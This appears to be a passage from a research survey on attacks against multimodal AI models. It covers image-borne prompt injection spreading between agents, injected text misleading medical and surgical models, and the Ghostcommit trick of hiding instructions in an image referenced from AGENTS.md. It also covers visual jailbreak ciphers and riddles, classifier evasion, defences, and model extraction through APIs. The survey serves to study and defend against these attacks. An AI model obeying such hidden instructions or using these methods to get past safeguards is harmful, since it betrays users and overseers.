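The replies were slightly less normal than Fu and colleagues suggest. Human judges rated 37% of answers about the picture natural and reasonable with the attack, and 48% without it. GPT-4 picked out an attacked reply from among three clean ones 83% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. But a real user sees only one reply and has no clean ones to compare it with.

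### A picture that spreads between agents

Agents that exchange pictures could pass an attack on to each other. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated this with copies of LLaVA-1.5 that chatted in random pairs. Each agent had an album of recent pictures. In every round, half the agents each chose a picture from their album and asked another agent about it, and that agent saved the picture.

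For the attack to spread, the software that searches the album had to choose the picture whatever the agent was planning to discuss, and the picture had to make both the agent asking the question and the agent answering it produce the harmful text. Gu and colleagues used records of ordinary chats to optimise one picture for all three requirements.

They model the spread like an epidemic. If *c* is the share of agents that carry the picture, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, then

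dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, the share settles at 75%. The picture dies out when β ≤ 2γ, which in this case means γ of 0.4 or more. That condition gives defenders a precise goal, but Gu and colleagues knew of no practical defence that achieves it. Shrinking the albums from ten pictures to two, so that agents discarded pictures sooner, meant that it took only five or six more rounds for 90% of agents to be misbehaving.

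Gu and colleagues put the picture in one album in runs with 256 agents. By round 16, between 88% and 94% of the agents had produced the exact harmful text at least once, and by round 24 more than 99% had. The attack also worked on InstructBLIP and on a mixed population of both models. When the researchers used a larger perturbation budget to prepare the picture for random flipping, resizing and compression, these changes made the spread less steady but didn't stop it.

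According to the paper's subtitle, a single image can jailbreak a million agents, and the caption of its main figure describes the attacker infecting one agent and reaching nearly all of them in 27 to 31 rounds. But according to the text, the million-agent run started with the picture in 1,024 albums, to save computation. Starting from one carrier, it would take about 34 rounds to reach a million even with perfect transmission, because only half the carriers ask questions in each round and so their number grows by at most half per round on average. The broader claim still holds, because under the same conditions a thousand times as many agents adds fewer than 20 rounds.

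A bigger problem is that the setup was unrealistic. The agents were copies of one or two small open models, the attacker had their weights, and every agent saved and forwarded pictures from strangers. Readable instructions, in a picture or as text, infected none of the 256 agents. This matches what Bagdasaryan and colleagues found, but it probably happened because LLaVA reads poorly, so it is weak evidence about models that read well.

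### Agents that browse the web and operate computers

Attacks on agents matter because agents can act, so researchers began to measure what agents did instead of the text they produced. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) introduced VWA-Adv, 200 adversarial tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment of working websites. Each task pairs an ordinary job with an attacker's goal and an image or text that the attacker controls. A script then checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The designers chose goals that an agent can't achieve just by doing the original job properly.

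That is a more demanding test than matching a string, because an agent may need to take several correct steps to do what the attacker wants, and it may fail through incompetence. A weak agent can therefore look secure but become less secure as it improves. *MIP against Agent* (2025) extends the threat to agents that operate a whole computer, using malicious image patches designed to hijack them. Such agents commonly work from screenshots, which include any content that strangers have placed on the screen.

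### Medical images

By 2024 commercial models could read text in images well enough for plainly written instructions to work as attacks. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images of cancers from 18 patients, including scans, endoscopy, tissue slides and photographs of skin, and asked four commercial models to describe each one. In 594 attacks they added an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy. They placed it in the text prompt, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it.

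The attack raised the share of cancers missed from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Instructions in the preceding picture had less effect.

Low-contrast words were about as effective as obvious ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core. They worked less well on the Claude models, and Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers with them, fewer than with no attack. Faint text can't have helped the model detect cancers, so this result shows how noisy a study of 18 pictures is, though the increases in missed cancers are far too large to be noise. Every picture showed a cancer, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. No hospital should be relying on a model that misses a fifth of obvious tumours in the first place.

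Zhang, Qadir and colleagues ran a larger test in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026), using 100 surgical video clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No attack | Injected text prompt | Words in early frames only | Words throughout the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 71 | 50 |
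| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 61 | 22 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 44 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 39 | 16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant and occasionally warned that a watermark in the video was out of place. In a separate test on bleeding, text styled as device information lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, the same drop that a conspicuous overlay caused. Asking the models to reason step by step helped Qwen but hurt o4-mini-high. The false text also caused errors in intermediate steps, such as judging how the blood was flowing, so the models weren't simply detecting the bleeding and then following an instruction to deny it.

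This may be because the text in the bleeding test gave no instruction. It stated that no bleeding had been detected, which is false evidence, much like the "iPod" label on the apple. A model that refused every instruction in an image could still be misled by it. Zhang and colleagues call this prompt injection, but a defence that works against instructions might have no effect on it.

The attacker has to alter the picture on its way to the model, for example by tampering with the connection between the endoscope and the software, or with a scan that arrives from another clinic. Someone with that access could also swap the whole picture for a healthy one, but adding words is much easier, and the same few words work on any patient.

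### Closed models and coding assistants (2026)

Getting a closed model to take a harmful action is harder than misleading a medical model with a caption that gives no sign of an attack. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found existing visual injections much less effective when the attacker had no access to the weights and wanted a materially harmful result. Its own attack did get exact harmful outputs from frontier models available only through an API, while the user's request was realistic and innocent. It also found that adding an image can make a text injection succeed where the text alone fails, and checking each input separately could miss such an attack.

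Ding and colleagues also attacked closed models, by optimising the picture so that surrogate models would represent it much like an image of the typed instruction. This gives the attacker a target that a jailbreak lacks, since any model that can read will recognise a picture of the words. Covert injection may therefore transfer between models more like false descriptions than like jailbreaks. Ding and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on two image-understanding tasks, neither of which required the model to take an action.

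*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) studies attackers who can change the image but not the user's text, such as a stranger who posts an image online. In some earlier attacks, the attacker alters the user's text to change the task and uses the image only to support the false answer. The image-only attack is harder because the image has to change both the task and the answer.

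In July 2026, the academic ASSET Research Group demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack on AI coding assistants. Many software projects accept changes from outsiders as pull requests, which a person or an AI reviewer checks before merging. The researchers first tried a pull request with a plain instruction to leak the project's file of passwords and keys. Two AI reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, caught it immediately, according to the Cyber Security News article *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*.

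They then split the instruction between two files. AGENTS.md, where projects keep standing guidance for coding agents, now contained only a dull note about working out a "build constant" from an image in the documentation. The rest of the instruction was in that image, a PNG file. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), a coding agent could later follow those instructions while doing another task.

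FigStep used the same trick against GPT-4V's text filter, but here the attacker is someone other than the user. The reviewer read only harmless-looking text, while the agent that later opened the picture also read the instructions inside it. Image-scaling attacks rely on a similar mismatch between the picture on the user's screen and the one the model receives. An attacker needs only one difference between what the checker sees and what the model sees, and developers keep introducing new ones.

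### Demonstrations and attacks in use

All the work above is research, including the InkJect and Ghostcommit demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes other demonstration attacks, which four teams published within ten days in July 2026. Their targets ranged from Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, to the memory that agents keep between tasks.

Criminals have started to use prompt injection too, but most reported cases seem to involve text. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate the recipient and the recipient's AI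 assistant at once. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. These reports are better evidence of intent than of damage, because finding a malicious email or website doesn't show that any agent obeyed it.

OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in the list it published in August 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement rather than a count of attacks, though they may be right to worry early. An attacker who can hide text in a web page has little reason to use images until text filters work well. Ghostcommit suggests that they already do in code review.

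### Three replies, and what each leaves exposed

Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority over the user's, and to treat anything in a file, web page or picture as information only. This directly addresses the missing boundary between instructions and information, and should help most against readable commands, however faint or small. Prompting can also have some effect. When Clusmann and colleagues told the models to behave ethically, successful injections fell from 65% to 28% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did not fall significantly on the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer didn't reliably help.

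A model can rank instructions only if it recognises them as instructions. A false caption on a surgical video isn't an instruction, and neither was Howard's sixth problem. An optimised perturbation like that of Fu and colleagues contains no request and directly raises the probability of the command, so the model may never compare sources. Some files also have real authority. A coding agent is supposed to follow AGENTS.md, so an outsider who gets a change into that file gains that authority.

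Another response is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. *GitInject* (2026), a study of AI agents in automated software pipelines, uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, can communicate with the outside world, and reads untrusted content. Removing any one of these prevents a stranger's text from making the agent send out private data. Fu and colleagues likewise recommended strict authorisation for tools as a last line of defence. The advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the instruction or on the model noticing it.

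This restriction makes agents much less useful, however. An agent that reviews pull requests has to read what outsiders submit, needs access to the project, and posts comments that everyone can see, so it has all three by design. Outside communication is also easy to overlook. The hardest attack that Fu and colleagues tried used no email tool. The model wrote an image link with the conversation in the web address, so a chat window that loaded the image would send the conversation to the attacker. Limits on leaking data also don't prevent other harm. An agent without internet access can still delete files it is allowed to delete, and a model that can only answer questions can still describe a tumour as healthy tissue.

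The system can also ask the user to confirm anything consequential, such as a payment or a deletion. This would have exposed the invisible commands in Fu and colleagues' experiment, because the user would notice an unexpected request to delete all their email. Confirmation works less well when the action looks like part of the task. Someone who has asked an agent to build a program may well approve a "build constant" without wondering where it came from, and people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them. Some pipelines have nobody to ask, and *GitInject* studies those in which an outsider's contribution starts the agent before any maintainer has approved it. For medical advice, Clusmann and colleagues recommend that a doctor check the image, which serves the same purpose. This is a good safeguard if the doctor actually looks, but it takes much of the time the model was meant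 to save.

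## How current models hold up, and which defences work (2024 to 2026)

The newest commercial models refuse far more jailbreak images than the models of 2023 did, but the improvement varies widely between models. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests in a code made of symbols and sent them to six recent models. The attack worked on 8% of the requests to GPT-5.2 and 98% of those to Gemini 3 Flash.

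Each of the four attacks has a text version, to test whether a model that refuses a disguised request in text will also refuse it in pictures. None of the attacks needs gradients or access to the weights.

### Four disguises, in pictures and in text

Azulay and colleagues took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. In the visual cipher, each word of a request has its own symbol. One image shows the key, with some unrelated words mixed in, and another shows the request written in symbols.

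The other three attacks replace up to four telling words in each request with blanks, leaving a harmless sentence, and use pictures to suggest the missing words. In object replacement, an image generator takes a realistic scene containing a harmful object and swaps the object for something like a banana, so that only the surroundings hint at the original. Text replacement does the same to a word on a book cover, film poster or sign. The last attack uses picture riddles, in which two rows show a relation and the third is missing its answer.

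The message always told the model to work out the hidden meaning first and then do the task. Without this instruction, models often just described the pictures.

The text version of the cipher used nonsense words and a typed key. For both kinds of replacement, the control was a set of sentences in which a harmless word replaced the harmful one. The riddles appeared in words instead of pictures. The cipher gives the fairest comparison because both versions contain the same words, whereas a photograph and a sentence never offer quite the same clues.

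Three models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The majority decided, and ties went to the less harmful verdict. An attack succeeded on a request if any of five attempts got full compliance. For riddles, it succeeded if any combination of the candidate riddles got full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

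| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher in pictures | 40.9 | 97.5 | 14.5 | 8.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| Cipher in text | 10.7 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| Object replaced in a picture | 4.1 | 52.0 | 45.6 | 11.5 | 41.1 | 35.6 |
| Word replaced in a picture | 12.9 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 14.4 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
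| Word replaced in text | 8.1 | 58.8 | 19.0 | 16.9 | 39.0 | 29.5 |
| Riddles in pictures | 13.8 | 52.2 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 38.4 | 29.6 |
| Riddles in text | 39.6 | 67.9 | not given | 24.5 | 62.3 | 51.6 |

### Is there a safety gap between pictures and text?

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to harmful intent in pictures. Their best evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the picture cipher worked for 65 of the 159 requests and the text cipher for 17. Claude refused 95% of individual attempts in text but only 46% in pictures. It misunderstood another 37% of the picture attempts, so it would probably have given more harmful answers if it had been better at decoding symbols.

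The evidence from GPT-5.2 is much weaker. Its rates of 8.2% and 5.7% correspond to 13 and 9 requests, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 13 requests, 11 asked for misinformation.

Across the whole table, picture attacks worked better than their text versions in 11 comparisons and worse in 12. Text riddles worked better than picture riddles on every model with figures for both. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to models misunderstanding the picture riddles, which are vaguer. That seems right for Qwen3-VL-235B, which misunderstood 70% of the picture riddles and 38% of the text ones. Of the riddles it understood, it complied fully with 56% of the picture ones and 55% of the text ones.

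Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain Claude Haiku's results. With misunderstandings excluded, Claude complied with 17% of the picture riddles and 35% of the text riddles, so it was still safer with pictures. For the cipher, the same adjustment widens the gap, with Claude complying with 21% of the pictures and 4% of the text. These figures are rough, since a model can refuse something it hasn't understood, but they suggest that Claude is vulnerable to certain kinds of picture rather than to pictures in general.

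Azulay and colleagues also measured the refusal signal inside Qwen3-VL-32B, using an earlier finding that refusal in language models largely follows one direction in their internal vectors. The signal was stronger for openly harmful text than for openly harmful pictures, which supports a gap between the two media. But it was weakest for the replacement attacks, in both text and pictures, so hiding the harmful word seems to weaken the signal more than switching from text to pictures does.

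Claude's results with the cipher show that a model that behaves well with text may not behave well with pictures. But Azulay and colleagues overstate the failure when they call it "systematic and broadly reproducible", because the choice of model made far more difference than the choice of medium, even within one model family. The picture cipher succeeded on 98% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash and 15% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

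A low attack success rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe, since some attacks fail only because the model misunderstands them. Both Qwen models misunderstood between 45% and 64% of the replacement attempts and refused only 2% to 16%. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may get stronger as models get better at visual reasoning.

### Older attacks on newer models

Azulay and colleagues also retested FigStep, HADES and the three kinds of picture from MM-SafetyBench, using the same requests, judges and number of attempts (five). These are the success rates, in percent.

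| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 45.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 49.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench, typed words | 5.0 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated scenes | 6.3 | 22.2 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 11.5 | 20.3 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 60.8 | 44.6 |
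| HADES | 9.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 11.0 |

HADES once got harmful answers to 72% of instructions from Gemini Pro Vision, but it averages 13% here. FigStep, from 2023, has also become less effective on most models, but on Claude Haiku 4.5 it succeeded more often than any of the four new attacks. Typed text in an image can't fully explain this, because MM-SafetyBench's typed text succeeded on only 5% of requests to the same model. FigStep also gives the model an unfinished list to complete, which may explain the difference.

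On MM-SafetyBench, typed words were far more effective than generated scenes against LLaVA-1.5, but scenes now do better against all six models. This change is consistent with developers having started to train against typed requests, although nobody outside the companies can check.

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, testing five models on 313 requests with one attempt each. A model's resistance to one picture attack did not reliably carry over to another. FigStep succeeded on none of the requests to GPT-4o and 1% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on 73% of those to GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a small open model that reasons before it answers. An attack that mirrors or encodes the typed text and explains how to decode it succeeded 81% to 83% of the time on GPT-4o and at most 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another attack, which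 splits up each request and scatters the pieces across a collage, succeeded on 32% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some attack pictures work because of what they show. GPT-4o answered 1.3% of the requests without an attack, none with a harmless, unrelated picture added, and 28% with a collage. GPT-4o and most of the other models did not have the weakness that Li and colleagues found earlier in LLaVA-1.5, where even a blank picture weakened refusals.

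Chen and colleagues then tried to isolate which part of the picture matters by shuffling the generated scenes among the requests, so that each request came with a scene made for a different one. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack success rate fell by 12 percentage points, which fits the earlier suspicion that relevant pictures weaken refusals more. The effect wasn't statistically significant on their other four main models. A change in the white padding around the tiles of a collage was associated with a 19-point difference on Gemma-3-4B, which casts doubt on any simple explanation of why these attacks work.

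### Optimised pictures and the latest models

Cui and colleagues also tried UltraBreak, their optimised picture, on two larger closed models. It raised the success rate on GPT-5 only slightly, from 24% without an attack to 26%, and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30% to 20%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report much better results. They first optimise two separate jailbreak pictures, x₁ and x₂, and then look for a curved path of working pictures between them:

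φ(u) = (1 − u)²x₁ + 2u(1 − u)x_c + u²x₂

Here *u* runs from 0 to 1, and x_c is the picture that bends the path. The attacker adjusts x_c until the loss stays low along the whole path. On Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 pictures sampled from one such path succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 from the straight line between its endpoints. Successful pictures therefore seem to form connected regions, so blocking one known picture gives very little protection.

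Zhang and colleagues help the attack transfer by recording how a target responds to various pictures and training two small classifiers on the results. One predicts whether the target will answer, the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful, and both guide the optimisation. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the main surrogate, the attack averaged 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 20% for FigStep.

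This is the strongest evidence so far that optimised jailbreak images can work on large closed models. But Zhang and colleagues don't report the rate for those two models without an attack, which Cui and colleagues found can be high, so the lead of about 25 points over FigStep is more informative than the 42% and 47%.

GPT models have done comparatively well in other evaluations too. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that GPT-5.2 stayed safe in 97% of its adversarial tests with images and text, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL fell to about 60% on one benchmark. But *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 95% against five mainstream models, using a system that automatically selects and combines known tricks.

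### Training the model to refuse

The most direct defence is to include harmful pictures in safety training. In 2024, Zong and colleagues trained open VLMs on VLGuard, a small set of harmful and harmless requests with pictures, and cut the success rates of several black-box attacks to nearly zero.

Developers now generate much of this training material automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models that write jailbreaks, some of which go into training. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on disallowed requests that combined text and images. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

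Comparisons like this tend to favour the newer model. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from attackers told to break earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. OpenAI acknowledges this and, as a partial remedy, took half the prompts from an attacker that had contributed nothing to the training data.

The usual drawback of a defence is that the model also refuses harmless requests that look like harmful ones. For example, a model trained to treat typed text in pictures as suspect may become less useful for reading documents. But OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones, so the trade-off isn't fixed.

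### Protecting the encoder and cleaning the picture

Safety training usually teaches the language model what to refuse, but image perturbations act earlier, in the vision encoder. Ye and colleagues point out that developers commonly freeze the encoder while they train the rest of a VLM, which leaves the encoder without any defence of its own.

An adversarially trained encoder addresses this. The developer copies the original encoder E and trains the copy, E_θ, to

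minimise the average of max ‖E_θ(x + δ) − E(x)‖, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each photograph *x*, the developer looks for the perturbation δ that most changes the output of the encoder copy, then trains the copy to bring that output closer to the original encoder's output for the clean photograph. Ordinary pictures keep roughly the same vectors, so the trained copy can replace the original encoder without retraining the language model.

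Adversarially training the vision encoder takes extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, as it did with older image classifiers. The protection is strongest within the perturbation budget used in training, which an attacker who is also the user can ignore. The training doesn't help against FigStep, which depends on the encoder reading the picture correctly.

Cleaning the input takes fewer resources. Software can compress, blur, resize or slightly crop every picture, which disrupts perturbations that depend on exact pixel values. But attackers can prepare for this by adding noise during optimisation, as Rahmatullaev and colleagues did, and Zhang and colleagues say that their pictures still work after resizing, compression, cropping and blur. Heavier cleaning would stop more attacks, but it would also erase details the model needs to read, such as the small print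 in a contract.

A related defence is to reject suspicious pictures. Chen and colleagues tested a simple screen that measured how much detail each tile of a collage had and how well the tile compressed, but it couldn't reliably tell attack tiles from harmless photographs. Typed text is even harder to screen this way because it looks like any other document.

### Turning pictures into text

If a model refuses harmful text more reliably than harmful pictures, it makes sense to describe the picture in words and have the model answer from the description. This also removes most of any adversarial perturbation in the image. The defence would probably have helped LLaVA-1.5 a lot, since that model gave far fewer harmful answers when a request came without a picture.

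Replacing an image with a text description assumes that the model is safer with text, which depends on the model and the attack. The cipher results for Claude Haiku 4.5 support this assumption, but the riddle results go against it. A good description would turn a picture riddle into a text riddle, and text riddles worked almost three times as often on Claude as picture riddles.

This defence also assumes that the description is right. If an attacker has made the encoder encode a weapon as a kitchen, the description will mention a kitchen. A description also always omits some detail, which may not matter for a question about a holiday photograph but would for a chart or a medical scan. Generating the description also takes time. One way to reduce both the loss of detail and the delay is to use the description only when a first answer looks harmful.

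### Checking the answer

An output classifier checks the model's answer before it reaches the user and blocks it if it looks harmful. It doesn't matter whether the request arrived as a cipher, a riddle or a perturbation, because a useful harmful answer usually has to be in plain language. Azulay and colleagues tested a classifier with only 0.6 billion parameters on answers to the picture cipher, and it flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals.

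Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known version. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model writes them. In Anthropic's automated text tests, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by about 24%.

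If a classifier adds four refusals per thousand conversations but only one conversation in ten thousand is dangerous, almost everyone it stops is innocent. The company also has to choose how cautious to be. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but too close to harmful ones to allow. It widened this margin for Claude Fable 5, blocking more harmless requests to be more confident of stopping harmful ones.

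Output classifiers are useful against jailbreaks that produce recognisably harmful answers. They don't help against false descriptions, and they struggle with answers that are harmful only in context.

### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence on old attacks only measures how well it works against attackers who don't know about it. Suppose a company blurs all incoming images, and the success rate of a set of old attack images falls from 80% to 5%. An attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the optimisation and search for an image that still works after blurring. Attackers can also adapt to classifiers by probing them until something passes.

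*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking as the strongest current attack on deployed classifiers. The attack evaded them almost every time and barely affected the quality of the model's answers. The paper covers text jailbreaks on Claude models, but a classifier that reads only answers faces much the same problem whatever form the request takes.

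Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost under 8% at its highest reasoning effort. Elaborate jailbreaks used to make models worse at their task, so developers could hope that a jailbroken model's answers would be of little use. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on that loss of performance when they argue that a model is safe.

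A proper test therefore lets the attacker see the defence, or at least respond to it, and then measures the whole system. OpenAI tests Astra with attackers that adapt over several turns and were not used in its training. But its jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, so they cover only one layer of the system. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) tests its attack against four defences and counts a success only if the answer is harmful and passes the guardrail.

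Layering defences helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If 10% of attacks succeed against a model and a classifier misses 10% of the harmful answers, only 1% of attacks should get through, provided the failures are independent. But an attacker who can see the results will keep the few attacks that beat both layers and reuse them.

### Judges, attempts and baselines

Two of the studies above tested FigStep on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Azulay and colleagues found that a single attempt worked on 4% of requests, and Zhang and colleagues found 20%. The attack and the model were nominally the same, but the studies used different requests and judges, and Google may have changed the model in between. FigStep's results on GPT-4o are even further apart, at 48% in the original paper and zero in Chen and colleagues' test, although the original allowed five attempts.

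The choice of judge accounts for part of this. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rate how specific and convincing each answer was, and switching to another company's judge changed the success rates by up to 18 percentage points. Their judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, which is 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Many claimed differences between attacks are smaller than the disagreement between judges.

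Azulay and colleagues' three judges all gave the same grade to 84% of answers, and one judge rarely graded an answer as a refusal when another graded it as full compliance. Two of the judges were also target models, so they graded some of their own answers. The judges could also agree on a wrong grade. One request, posed as a riddle, asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants, which can cause botulism. Qwen3-VL-235B misread the riddle and wrote a letter to a beekeeper about feeding a child, which all three judges graded as full compliance.

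The number of attempts matters as much. The picture cipher worked against Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15% of requests at the first attempt and 41% within five. If every attempt at every request had the same independent 15% chance of success, five attempts would work on 56% of requests, so some requests must be much harder than others. Repeating FigStep on Gemini 3 Flash did not raise its success rate. The riddle figures are less comparable, because a request with four hidden concepts and three candidate riddles for each allows up to 81 combinations.

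OpenAI reports that Astra resists 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in its automated tests. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. For jailbreaks, OpenAI counts a success only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt the attacker is allowed, which is closer to what a determined attacker faces.

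Attack success rates are hard to interpret without the rate when there is no attack. On Cui and colleagues' test, that rate was 24% for GPT-5 and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are unlikely to help with a quarter of all serious harmful requests, so many of the questions were probably mild or the judge was too quick to count answers as harmful. UltraBreak raised GPT-5's rate by only two points, to 26%, but the attack would have looked moderately successful if the paper had reported only the 26%.

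A model can also look safe because the attacker was weak. *ADVERSA* (2026) used one language model to attack others over several turns of text. The attacking model sometimes refused, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 3 of its 10 possible attack turns in one test for that reason. The study also had only five conversations per model, so its ranking means little.

People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have broken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. A company concerned with serious harm and a hacker who wants any forbidden answer can classify the same reply differently.

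## Copying a model through its answers (2016 to 2026)

When a company sells access to a model, someone who collects enough of its answers can work out facts about the model or train another one on them. An extractor may want the model's abilities, its weights or its design. Copying the abilities means building a second model that does the same job, even if its weights are completely different. The design includes the type of model and the number and width of its layers. Companies often keep these details secret because they could help competitors and attackers.

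An extractor can often get all of these at once from a small model. Researchers have recovered only a small fraction of the weights of large commercial models and a few facts about their design. Abilities are much easier to copy, and the US and Chinese governments are now arguing about this copying.

### Solving for the weights of small models

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers train classifiers on their servers and query them over the internet. The services returned a precise probability with each label. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that these probabilities were often enough to recover the whole model. A logistic regression with *d* inputs has *d* weights and a constant, and each probability gives one equation, so *d* + 1 queries are normally enough to find them all, as three were for the spam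 filter.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts and then attacked them as an outsider would. They copied one Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

BigML mainly offered decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input and so give the attacker no equation to solve. But the probability a tree returned depended on the training examples that had followed the same path through it, so it was nearly unique to that path. The researchers could find each test by changing the input and watching when the probability changed. The larger of their two trees took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes, which would have cost between 40 cents and $20 at BigML's prices.

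The obvious defense is to return only labels, which increased the number of queries needed to copy some models, including neural networks, by a factor of up to 100. The copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of the input space. Since copying a model had cost only a few dollars, even a hundredfold increase would do little to protect a valuable one.

### Right answers and the same answers

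Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 pictures correctly. A copy that gets all 100 right agrees with it on only 90. A copy that repeats its ten mistakes agrees on all 100 but is right on only 90. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call these two goals accuracy and fidelity:

accuracy = Pr[copy(x) = correct label]

fidelity = Pr[copy(x) = target(x)]

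A thief who wants to use the model without paying for it needs accuracy and has no reason to copy the errors. Someone studying the target, perhaps to prepare another attack, needs fidelity, which includes copying the errors because they may be what interests the attacker most.

The strictest version of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy agrees with the target on every possible input. Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights. In a common kind of network, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker couldn't distinguish the two versions with any number of queries.

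Extracting a functionally equivalent copy can also take an impractical number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that return zero everywhere except in one tiny region, which an extractor has to find by searching. If the inputs are ordinary pixel values with 256 levels, such a network only 30 neurons wide could require about 10^24 queries. Nobody designs real networks like this, but the example shows that no method can work efficiently on all networks. Their method recovered the weights of two-layer networks, given very precise outputs.

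For bigger networks, researchers trained a copy on the target's answers, which works well for accuracy but rarely gives perfect fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all of the target's training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the target only 93.4% of the time. Training involves random choices, so even the owner might not do much better by training the same model again.

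### Training a copy on the answers

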